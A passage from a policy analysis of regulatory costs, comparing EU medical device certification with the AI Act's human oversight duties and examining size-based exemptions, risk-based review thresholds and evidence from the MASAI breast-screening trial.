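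Small manufacturers are probably worse off than larger ones because much of a certificate's cost is fixed, but how much worse off is unknown. The burden depends on how many devices a company makes and how well each sells, as well as on headcount. A small company with one successful device may find the cost easier to bear than a medium-sized one with 40 devices that each sell a few hundred units.

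### More than a year of waiting

Notified bodies usually take 13–24 months to issue certificates that cover both a quality management system and a product, according to the survey in the Commission's evaluation. Certificates for a quality management system alone usually take 6–18 months. Azamatov and colleagues report that MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, found an average of 19–22 months for medical devices in its survey of manufacturers. The association's members have an interest in showing long delays, but its figures fall within the notified bodies' 13–24 month range.

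Small manufacturers don't seem to wait much longer than large ones. In one part of the industry survey, the median time before a notified body began reviewing a product's technical documents was three months for SMEs and six for large companies. The review itself took 14.3 months for SMEs and 13.7 for large companies. But the same delay can be more damaging to a small firm. A large company can pay its staff from sales of other products, while a start-up that spends €100,000 a month and has nothing else to sell needs €2 million from investors to survive a 20-month wait.

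A shortage of notified bodies caused many of the early delays. Each body needs official approval to work under the new rules, and getting it has taken 1,041 days on average. By October 2025, 51 had been approved, and manufacturers and other stakeholders no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices.

Manufacturers themselves account for about half of the certification time. In the notified-body survey, 71% of respondents said that more than half of the clinical or performance evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. This may partly reflect unclear rules, since only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought that official guidance made the law clearer. A company without regulatory specialists is more likely to submit a poor file, so the shortage of expertise can delay its certification as well as raise its costs.

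### Withdrawn products and missing innovations

Nobody knows how many devices have disappeared from the European market because of the regulation. The European Commission considers a credible estimate impossible, because the EU has never had a complete register of devices on sale. By October 2024, manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications under the new regulation and obtained 10,554 certificates. The evaluation describes the number of certificates as comparable with that under the old rules, although it gives the old total as 25,034. The difference between the two totals doesn't show how many products were lost, since many applications were still in progress and one certificate can cover several devices.

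Some of the reasons manufacturers gave for discontinuing devices, such as low sales and too little revenue to justify approval, are consistent with a high fixed cost. If recertifying an old device costs €386,000 and the device earns €50,000 a year, the manufacturer needs almost eight years to recover the cost, before paying for yearly checks. A device for a rare disease may never sell enough to recover it. But manufacturers also cited products reaching the end of their life, which they might have dropped anyway.

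Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if this could seriously harm patients or public health. The Commission had received about 40 such notices by the time of its evaluation, and around a third concerned devices with no alternative. There were few notices compared with the thousands of certificates, but the loss could be serious for the patients affected. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals reported a device shortage over three years, but the pandemic and supply problems also contributed.

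The effect on innovation is equally hard to isolate. The European market grew by 6% a year on average over the past decade, and medical technology patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. There was no collapse, but growth might have been faster under looser rules. Companies can also develop a device in Europe and launch it elsewhere. Azamatov and colleagues cite a survey in which manufacturers increasingly sought their first approval outside the EU. Under the old rules, European patients often received complex devices several years before Americans did, sometimes on too little evidence.

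A long wait for a certificate can discourage development even if the manufacturer eventually gets one, because a patent runs from the date of filing and the wait uses up part of its term. One economic model in the review by Azamatov and colleagues predicted that three extra years of protection for Class III devices would increase development effort for the EU market by about 13%, or total effort by 5.6% when the model also included the American market. These figures don't measure how much innovation has already been lost.

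The regulation also coincided with mergers and acquisitions in the industry, but Azamatov and colleagues found no study that separated its effect from other causes. Consolidation had begun before the regulation, partly because large companies earn steady income from servicing their equipment. The European evidence on this point is weaker than Rogers's because the new rules covered nearly all devices at once, which left no obvious comparison group.

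It is also unclear how much safer patients are. No major scandal has occurred under the new rules, but serious incident reports rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024, which could reflect more harm or better reporting. Most devices on the market had entered it under the old rules, so any improvement may take years to appear.

### The attempt to simplify the rules

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the regulation. The proposal includes deadlines for certification, a faster route for breakthrough devices and simpler requirements for low- and medium-risk products. Notified bodies would charge half their usual fees for "orphan devices", which the Commission describes as devices used for fewer than 12,000 patients a year in the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), SMEs could also get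 reduced rates for some services the Commission charges for.

The Commission forecasts savings of €3.3 billion a year, of which €2.4 billion is administrative, but it made this forecast without a full impact assessment. Halving the fees would reduce the reported cost of a product certificate by only about 9%, because fees are less than a fifth of it. Simpler evidence requirements could save small manufacturers much more.

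As of October 2026, the proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. But some deadlines are already law under a separate regulation, which the Commission published in May 2026 and which applies from 25 February 2027. Notified bodies will have at most 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality management system, 90 days to assess the technical documents and 20 days to issue the certificate. The total is 260 days, or about eight and a half months, plus permitted interruptions while the manufacturer answers questions. The deadlines come with no extra staff, so some notified bodies may struggle to meet them.

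From 2028, notified bodies must also publish how long their assessments take and how much the assessments cost, which will give researchers figures that do not depend on voluntary surveys.

For AI, the Commission proposed a larger change, moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the AI Act would then have applied to AI-enabled devices only to a limited extent. Articles 14 and 26 would no longer have directly bound the devices' makers and users, although the Commission could have written similar requirements into device law.

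Lawmakers rejected this move in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The maker of an AI-enabled device that needs a notified body will therefore have duties under both laws from 2 August 2028. It can build on an existing quality management system, but must add the AI Act's oversight measures to the product and its documentation.

### When a clinician's judgement replaces approval

In the United States, some software escapes device regulation altogether if a clinician can check the basis for its advice. Congress created this exemption for clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

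- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

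A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the relevant guideline, the patient's allergies and the laboratory results could qualify, but one that looks for tumours on a scan could not, however clearly it shows the basis for its findings. Most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised are for radiology, so they are excluded.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on applying these conditions, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

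The exemption replaces a fixed cost for the vendor with a cost for the hospital that grows with use. Suppose FDA clearance would cost the vendor of the antibiotic program $1 million, and a doctor paid $120 an hour needs one minute, or $2 of time, to check each recommendation. If 50 hospitals each use the program 10,000 times a year, the checks take $1 million of doctors' time annually. With only two hospitals, the checks cost $40,000 a year, and the vendor could probably never have recovered the cost of clearance.

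The exemption is therefore most valuable for products with few users, which often come from small vendors. For a popular product, approval could be cheaper overall, since the vendor pays for it once while hospitals pay for checks as long as they use the software. But approval saves hospitals money only if it lets doctors check less. If doctors would examine every recommendation anyway, the exemption saves the vendor $1 million and costs the hospitals nothing extra.

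The law requires only that a clinician be able to review the advice. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept the antibiotic without reading the guideline. The hospital then saves the $2, the vendor still avoids the cost of approval, and the patient bears the risk of a mistake that neither the FDA nor the doctor checked for. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, doctors who looked at an AI's predictions were no more accurate on average, so even careful review does not fully replace testing the product.

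To qualify for the exemption, a vendor also has to make the software's reasoning clear enough to review. This is easy for software that follows a published guideline, but hard for a neural network that combines hundreds of measurements. The exemption may therefore favour simpler products, even where a more complex one would give better advice.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a vendor can't take its system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who reviews the output. The vendor of a credit-scoring system pays for documentation and a quality management system, and the bank still pays for oversight. A human role helps the vendor avoid these duties only as evidence that the software merely prepares an assessment, and it doesn't help if the software profiles people.

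### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most important difference is outside certification. In the EU, most medical devices above the lowest class need certification from a notified body, while the vendors of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems assess their own products. These vendors pay no certification fees and don't have to wait for a certifier. The long waits that hurt small device makers are therefore a poor guide to what a credit-scoring start-up will face.

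Self-assessment mainly saves time rather than money. Fees make up only 6–18% of manufacturers' reported costs, so most of the expense would remain if device makers certified themselves. Some of the remaining expense pays for clinical evidence, which a credit-scoring vendor does not need. The rest goes to documentation, staff and procedures, which the AI Act also requires. The Commission's survey does not separate these two groups of costs, so it is unknown how much of the €883,000 for a quality management certificate would apply to an AI vendor.

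A certificate can also help a small firm. Rogers describes an older argument that strict approval attracts new companies because buyers trust products that have passed it. For the device types Rogers studied, more firms entered after the FDA relaxed its requirements, so the savings evidently mattered more than any loss of trust. But doctors already knew those established products, whereas a bank may know nothing about a new vendor's AI.

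The EU's device rules probably also caused more product withdrawals than the AI Act will. Manufacturers had to recertify their old devices or stop selling them, whereas the AI Act exempts most existing systems unless their design changes significantly.

None of the device studies measures what human oversight costs the organisations that use a product. The rules mainly bind manufacturers, and hospitals employed doctors to interpret scans and test results long before AI. By contrast, a bank that has automated its loan decisions may have to hire people for a job that no longer exists there.

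The comparison is closest for AI that is itself a medical device. From August 2028, the maker of a new diagnostic system will need a notified body to check the system's oversight measures as well as the rest of the device. Manufacturers of older medium-risk devices have until 31 December 2028 to certify them under the 2017 regulation, so notified bodies may face a last rush of those applications just as the AI assessments begin.

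## What exemptions by firm size do

The AI Act adjusts some duties to the size of the company as well as to the risk of its system. It gives SMEs lighter paperwork, easier access to supervised testing and lower maximum fines. Small mid-caps have received part of this relief since July 2026. But Articles 14 and 26 apply to companies of any size. A five-person lender that uses a high-risk scoring system needs a competent, trained overseer, just as a large bank does.

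### Who counts as small

The European Union's amending regulation takes its definition of SMEs from a 2003 Commission recommendation and its definition of small mid-caps from a 2025 one. To qualify as either, a company must be below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits.

| | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
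| Small mid-cap under the AI Act | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |
| Small mid-cap under the GDPR and some other laws, once amended | fewer than 1,000 | up to €200 million | up to €172 million |

Published summaries of the small mid-cap limits can mislead. ACT, for example, lists 750 employees and €150 million in turnover but omits the balance-sheet alternative, so a manufacturer with 600 staff, €170 million in turnover and €100 million in assets could wrongly conclude that it doesn't qualify.

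The higher limits come from a separate package of amendments, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). The European Parliament approved it in November 2026, but the Council had not yet formally adopted it, according to the Czech news report *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (První zprávy, 2026). Once it is in force, a company with 900 employees could be a small mid-cap under the GDPR and a large company under the AI Act.

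A company generally has to include the staff and turnover of firms that control it, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large bank is not an SME. A firm with few employees can also exceed the financial limits. An AI company with 40 employees, €300 million in turnover and €200 million in assets falls outside both categories.

Few EU companies are larger than SMEs. According to the Council's text, SMEs make up 99% of all EU companies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) estimates that about 31,000 of roughly 26 million firms have 250–499 employees.

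### What the relief covers

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system in proportion to company size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some parts of that system | Yes, if independent of other companies | No |
| Priority in national regulatory sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in the EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |
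| Lower maximum fines | For all infringements | For all except prohibited AI practices |

The documentation form is useful mainly because notified bodies must accept it in place of the full version. The Commission expected it to save small mid-caps about €2,000 per system.

The original Act already required every provider to scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation. The amendment only adds an explicit mention of SMEs and small mid-caps. Providers must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" that compliance requires.

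A simplified quality management system could save more, because setting up a full one is the largest expense for a small provider that doesn't have one. Under the original Act, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use this option. All SMEs now can unless they have partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up that is 30% owned by an industrial company is excluded. The saving depends on which parts a provider can simplify, which the Commission must set out in guidelines.

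In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. SMEs normally take part free of charge, and a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith doesn't risk fines under the Act for what it does there. Each EU country must have a sandbox running, alone or jointly with other countries, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the high-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems. A vendor that waits for one will therefore have little time to use what it learns.

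Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists priority access to sandboxes among the benefits for small mid-caps. The legal text gives them priority only in the EU-level sandbox, which is for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems in very large online platforms. A 400-person vendor of hiring software that uses another company's model would not get priority in any sandbox.

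Nearly all of the relief for small firms helps providers. A small lender that buys its scoring system doesn't write the technical documentation or run the quality management system, so simplifying those requirements doesn't directly save it money. Its main expense is the overseer's time, which the relief doesn't reduce.

### The same duty with a smaller fine

Under the Act, the simplified quality management system does not exempt firms from other requirements, expressly including Article 14. However, lower fines weaken the incentive to comply. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, including those on oversight, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs and small mid-caps.

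For a lender with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is therefore €300,000 instead of €15 million. Suppose a full-time overseer costs €64,000 a year and a lender without one has a 10% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine. The expected fine is €30,000 a year, so the lender saves money by breaking the law. With the €15 million maximum, the expected fine would be €1.5 million a year.

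In practice, an authority would be very unlikely to fine such a lender €15 million, because fines must be proportionate and authorities have to consider a small firm's economic viability. They can also order a company to correct a breach. But the example shows that small firms won't necessarily meet a duty just because it is left in place.

### Laws that do exempt small firms

The GDPR requires companies to keep a written record of how they process personal data. Those with fewer than 250 staff are exempt unless the processing is more than occasional, poses a risk to people or involves sensitive data. Monthly payroll is more than occasional, so almost every employer has to keep some records.

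Omnibus IV would raise the size limit for the record-keeping exemption to 1,000 employees. Companies within the limit would need records only for processing that is likely to pose a high risk, or that is a core activity for which they need a data protection officer. A 50-person lender could then stop keeping records of how it processes payroll data. It would probably still need them for credit scoring, because extensive automated evaluation counts as high-risk under the GDPR when it leads to decisions that seriously affect people. The right to human intervention would still apply regardless of company size.

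Colorado's 2024 AI statute drew a similar distinction. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk management programme or their own impact assessment, provided they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still had to explain adverse decisions and offer the same appeal with human review as larger deployers. Legislators postponed the statute to debate a rewrite, so it shows how an exemption can be designed but is not a reliable guide to Colorado's duties in late 2026.

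California exempts some small firms from human review. Its regulations on automated decisions, which take effect for businesses in 2027, apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. These are mainly companies with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million, though smaller ones are covered if they trade heavily in personal data. Under these rules, a restaurant chain with revenue of $10 million could use software to reject job applicants without offering an opt-out or an appeal to a person, and the applicants would bear the losses from any mistakes.

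SB 53, another California law, has applied since 1 January 2026 and concerns the safety of the most powerful AI models, not the review of individual decisions. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The extra work therefore falls on large labs, but revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can build. For example, Safe Superintelligence, an American AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

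### Why lighter rules for small firms can make sense

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, analysed when regulators should set weaker requirements for small businesses. One reason is that complying often has economies of scale, so the same rule costs a small firm more per unit sold. Another is that the regulator spends money inspecting each firm, however little harm that firm could cause.

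A simplified version of this reasoning, applied to oversight, is that a firm should have the duty only if

q × (h − v) > F + A

Here q is the number of decisions the firm makes a year, h is the harm that oversight prevents per decision, and v is the volume cost per decision. F is the firm's yearly fixed cost, and A is what the authority spends checking the firm.

Suppose F is €100,000, A is €5,000, v is €5 and h is €10. The duty is then worth its cost for firms that make more than 21,000 decisions a year. Imposing it on a lender that makes 200,000 decisions a year produces a net benefit of €895,000, while imposing it on one that makes 2,000 produces a net loss of €95,000. On these figures, the law should exempt the small lender, even though its applicants would suffer more mistakes.

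The cut-off of 21,000 decisions depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 2,000 if the small lender can buy ready-made procedures and training for €5,000, and to about 1,100 if oversight prevents €100 of harm per decision instead of €10. Cheaper compliance tools can therefore make an exemption unnecessary, and a high-stakes system may need oversight even at a very small firm.

### Small firms with dangerous systems

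The formula uses the number of decisions, but most size limits use staff or revenue. In many industries, larger firms also have larger effects, since a factory with more workers usually produces more goods and more pollution. But a ten-person AI vendor with 100 customers that each make 2,000 decisions a year affects as many people as the large lender does.

An exemption for firms with fewer than 50 staff could have covered Clearview AI, an American company with a few dozen employees. Yet its facial recognition database, which it built from billions of photos collected online, affected more people than most large companies' systems do. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million over the database in 2024.

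A small firm may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. A company with €200,000 in assets loses the same amount whether its product does €1 million or €50 million of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent the larger loss. Rules that apply before harm occurs therefore matter more for such a firm, unless it has insurance.

Small vendors could even lose some business because of an exemption. A bank would still have to oversee the scoring system it bought, so it might prefer a large vendor that had to build in the necessary controls.

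### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Size limits can also discourage growth. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French labour laws that applied to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a more demanding procedure for mass redundancies.

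The researchers used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Without such a limit, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, following a power law:

number of firms with n employees ∝ n^(−β)

If β is 2, for example, there should be about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. But in 2000, roughly 400 French manufacturers had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50, a drop of around 60%.

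The researchers estimated a cost from this pattern using a model in which more capable managers run larger firms. A manager who would otherwise employ 52 people stays at 49 to avoid the rules. One who would otherwise employ 200 accepts the rules but hires somewhat fewer people, because each employee costs more. The researchers based their estimate on the excess of firms just below 50 employees, the gap just above 50, and the lower number of large firms.

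France's rules for firms with 50 or more employees acted like a 2.3% tax on those firms' labour costs. Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP. It would have been 1.3% with fully flexible wages, but wages did not fall enough to prevent unemployment. Workers lost most, and large firms lost somewhat less. Small firms gained because they were exempt from the rules and paid lower wages. A size exemption can therefore shift part of a rule's cost to employees, including those of exempt firms.

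The effect on firms' actual size may be smaller than these data suggest. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in payroll declarations than in tax data. Some firms may have reported fewer employees than they had. The estimated loss leaves out whatever workers gained from a works council or safer workplaces.

The AI Act's limits should distort growth far less, because the main duties are the same above and below them. A company that reaches 750 employees loses a simplified form that saves it about €2,000 per system, which gives it little reason to stop hiring. The change in fines is larger. For a company with a turnover of €140 million, the maximum fine for an oversight breach rises from €4.2 million to €15 million, although this should matter only to a company that expects to break the rules.

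The Council's text describes a "cliff-effect" when companies outgrow the SME category and face the rules for large enterprises. The small mid-cap category raises the threshold for some of those rules from 250 to 750 employees. Delays can also soften the effect. An SME loses its status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive years, and since a 2019 reform, many French obligations apply only after five.

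A full exemption from oversight based on headcount would give firms a stronger incentive to stay below the limit, even by automating more. Because reviewers count as staff, a lender with 245 employees would lose the exemption if it hired five reviewers. If it instead replaced 50 loan officers with software, it would make more automated decisions but stay well below the limit, so nobody would have to oversee them.

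### The heaviest burden may be in the middle

People who favour relief for small firms often assume that the smallest firms pay the most relative to their size. Crain and Crain (2014), in a report for the National Association of Manufacturers, an American lobby group, estimated that federal regulation cost $11,724 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 staff and $9,083 in those with 100 or more. The Commission's paper on small mid-caps cites a similar claim from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, that EU regulation places a proportionally higher burden on both SMEs and small mid-caps.

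Trebbi and Zhang, whom Simkovic joined for a later version of their paper, reached a different result by looking at what American employers pay their staff to do. They used official descriptions of each occupation to estimate how much of its work consists of complying with regulation, and then calculated

compliance share = Σ (wages in each occupation × compliance share of its tasks) / total wages

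A hypothetical workplace pays $5 million in wages. Its compliance officer earns $80,000 and works only on compliance. Its accountants earn $200,000 in total and spend 10% of their time on compliance, which adds $20,000. The workplace therefore spends $100,000 on compliance, or 2% of its wage bill.

The share averaged 1.34% from 2002 to 2014. It rose with size up to around 500 employees, then fell. Exemptions and weaker enforcement could explain why it is low at small workplaces, and economies of scale could explain why it falls at large ones.

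The method misses some of what small firms spend. It counts employees' wages but not the fees of outside lawyers and consultants or the time an owner spends on forms. It also measures individual workplaces, so a branch with 20 staff may appear to spend little on compliance because its head office does the work. Businesses that closed or never opened because of regulation do not appear in the data.

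Even so, the study is good evidence against assuming that the smallest firms always bear the heaviest burden. But it measures what firms pay after exemptions, so it can't show what a small firm would pay without them. The AI Act still subjects small providers to most of its duties for high-risk systems, so a ten-person company that has to build a quality management system could pay far more per employee than one with 500 staff, as the 2021 cost study's formula implies.

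The peak at 500 employees somewhat supports extending SME relief to small mid-caps. But if the peak exists because American exemptions end below that size, extending similar exemptions could move the peak to larger firms. Small mid-caps are also not obviously struggling, since the Commission's paper reports that they tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs, though they share some of the same administrative problems.

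The AI Act also gave them very little relief. A company with 500 employees who earn €50,000 each has a wage bill of €25 million. If it spent the American average of 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance, it would spend €335,000 a year. The expected saving of about €2,000 on one system's documentation would be 0.6% of that amount.

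## Whether oversight can be scaled by risk

Rules that depend on a firm's size can miss a small company with a dangerous product. Rules that depend on risk avoid this problem and can work at two levels. Lawmakers can demand more oversight for some uses of AI, such as hiring, than for others, such as spam filtering. Within a single use, a firm can give more of its reviewers' time to the decisions most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. The AI Act classifies uses in detail but largely leaves providers and deployers to choose which decisions get more review.

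### Sorting uses of AI

The Act's high-risk list makes only coarse distinctions. It covers systems that decide on €500 consumer loans as well as systems that decide on mortgages, although a mistake about a mortgage usually costs far more. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm because it does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by vacancy;
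- it improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job advertisement;
- it looks for patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh grades, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
- it prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's certificates.

A provider whose system qualifies for the exemption avoids Article 14 and the other high-risk duties, while one whose system narrowly fails to qualify must meet all of them. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies and must document its assessment.

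Companies disagree with lawmakers about where to draw the lines between risk categories. Hacker, Kilian and Costas held 15 interviews and a workshop in September and October 2025 for their Bertelsmann Stiftung study. Most companies liked the idea of basing duties on risk but found it hard to tell which category their products belonged to. Several doubted that fixed categories could work, because the harm a system does depends on how a customer uses it.

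Companies in health care and finance said they already did most of what the Act requires, apart from human oversight. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, called human oversight the only "really new" element. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on bank risk management, and wanted regulators to add human oversight to those rules instead. If these companies are right, oversight accounts for a much larger share of a regulated bank's additional costs than the 27% in the 2021 cost study.

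Hacker and colleagues proposed moving oversight into each sector's own laws. Medical devices, machinery and similar products would no longer come directly under the AI Act. Lawmakers would have to update the sector laws by 2 August 2028, mainly by adding human oversight, and any sector without an update would automatically come back under the Act. Credit scoring and insurance would leave the high-risk list once financial law contained equivalent oversight rules. AI at work would get its own directive, which employers and unions would help prepare.

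The three researchers would also delete deployers' duties under Article 26 to monitor a high-risk system and to stop using it if it becomes dangerous. They argue that liability law already requires both. Deployers would still have to warn the provider and the authorities. One industrial company with more than 4,000 applications told them it feared an "insane administrative effort" if most of these came to count as AI.

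Sector laws could scale oversight more finely than one list for the whole economy. A banking rule could, for example, require more review for mortgages than for small loans. But lawmakers moved only machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Liability law is a poor substitute for monitoring in credit or hiring, where wronged applicants rarely sue. Hacker and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the interviews show which concerns exist but not how common they are. The German AI Association supported the study.

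The study also rejected a general exemption for SMEs, because their systems can do just as much harm.

### When a review is worth its cost

To scale review within a single use, a firm needs a rule for choosing cases. Reviewing a case is worth its cost if

p × d × h > c

Here p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, h is the harm the error would do and c is the cost of the review. The review threshold is the value of p at which p × d × h equals c, or c / (d × h). If a review costs €1.60, reviewers catch and correct half of all errors and an error does €400 of harm, the threshold is 1.60 / (0.5 × 400), or 0.8%.

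| Cost of review | Share of errors caught | Harm per error | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.60 | 50% | €400 | 0.8% |
| €1.60 | 50% | €4,000 | 0.08% |
| €1.60 | 50% | €40 | 8% |
| €1.60 | 10% | €400 | 4% |

Inaccurate reviewers raise the risk threshold above which review is worth paying for, because they catch fewer errors for the same money. Reviewers often miss errors, so a firm that assumes they catch most of them will pay for many reviews that achieve little.

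Suppose a tenth of a lender's 100,000 yearly decisions exceed the 0.8% threshold. If it reviews only those, its yearly review bill falls from €160,000 to €16,000. A lender with 2,000 decisions would save the same 90%, paying €320 instead of €3,200, provided it pays only for the minutes of review it uses.

Reviewing only the riskiest decisions leaves more errors uncaught, which harms applicants. Suppose the large lender's system makes 1,000 errors a year, 600 of them in the riskiest tenth of decisions. Reviewing every decision would catch 500 errors, while reviewing only the riskiest tenth would catch 300. The lender would save €144,000, and the 200 additional uncaught errors would cost applicants €80,000. The lender's savings would exceed the applicants' losses, but the applicants would get no compensation.

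The lender can use the same reasoning to decide how long a review should take. Suppose a three-minute review catches half of all errors, while a ten-minute review catches 90% and costs €5.33. The extra seven minutes cost €3.73 and catch another 40% of errors, so they are worth paying for when the chance of error exceeds 3.73 / (0.4 × 400), or about 2.3%. The lender could leave cases below 0.8% to the system, spend three minutes on those between 0.8% and 2.3%, and spend ten minutes on the rest.

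### A breast-screening trial with 100,000 women

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans need a second radiologist. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

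In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. On scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan themselves. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

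The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
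| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. The expected reduction was about 45%, since reading nine-tenths of the scans once and the rest twice averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Their rate was the main test of whether it was safe to drop the second reading. The researchers wanted to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% above the normal rate. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. In absolute terms, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*,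 the result is consistent with a range from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women.

MASAI is strong evidence that a risk score can direct experts' time without making screening worse. But the software also marked suspicious areas, which may explain much of the increase in detected cancers. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that low-risk cases can safely go without human review. Science Media Centre Spain notes in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

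Less work for radiologists also doesn't guarantee lower costs. *Cost-effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a consultancy's model for England, estimates that replacing one of two human readers with AI would cut the cost per screen only from £9.66 to £9.55, because the AI costs £4.72 and the reader costs £4.83. At that price, about 98% of the money saved on review would go to the AI vendor.

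A separate model, *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, predicts 0.13 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women with AI. But it estimates an additional cost of $303,279 for each year of life in full health gained, and concludes that AI is not good value at its current price. Both results depend heavily on vendors' prices, which could fall.

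### Systems that hand difficult cases to people

In MASAI, the AI score determined how many people read a scan. A deferral system instead decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. The simplest kind passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics for this in 1970. His rule resembles the review threshold in that a machine should hand over a case when its chance of error exceeds the cost of handing it over divided by the cost of an error.

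Low confidence is an imperfect guide, because people may also struggle with cases that are hard for the machine. Since about 2018, researchers have developed systems that "learn to defer" by estimating how well both the AI and the person would do. These systems pass a case on if

(p_AI − p_human) × h > c

where p_AI and p_human are the chances that the AI and the person get the case wrong. Suppose a lender's AI is wrong about 10% of self-employed applicants and its loan officers are wrong about 12%. Passing these cases to the officers would add errors. For applicants who have just changed jobs, the AI is wrong 4% of the time and the officers 1%. Passing on one of these cases prevents €12 of harm on average and costs €1.60. A rule based on the AI's confidence would give the officers the self-employed applicants first, even though they would be more useful on the others.

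Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on past mammograms from the United Kingdom. Compared with the usual two readers, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But these are estimates from existing records, in which radiologists had read a normal mix of easy and hard scans. Radiologists might do worse if they saw only the hard ones.

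Reviewers could also lose practice. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI routinely, the share of examinations in which they found a growth without its help fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The decline may have had other causes, but if reviewers do lose skill, their catch rate falls and the threshold a firm calculated earlier becomes too low.

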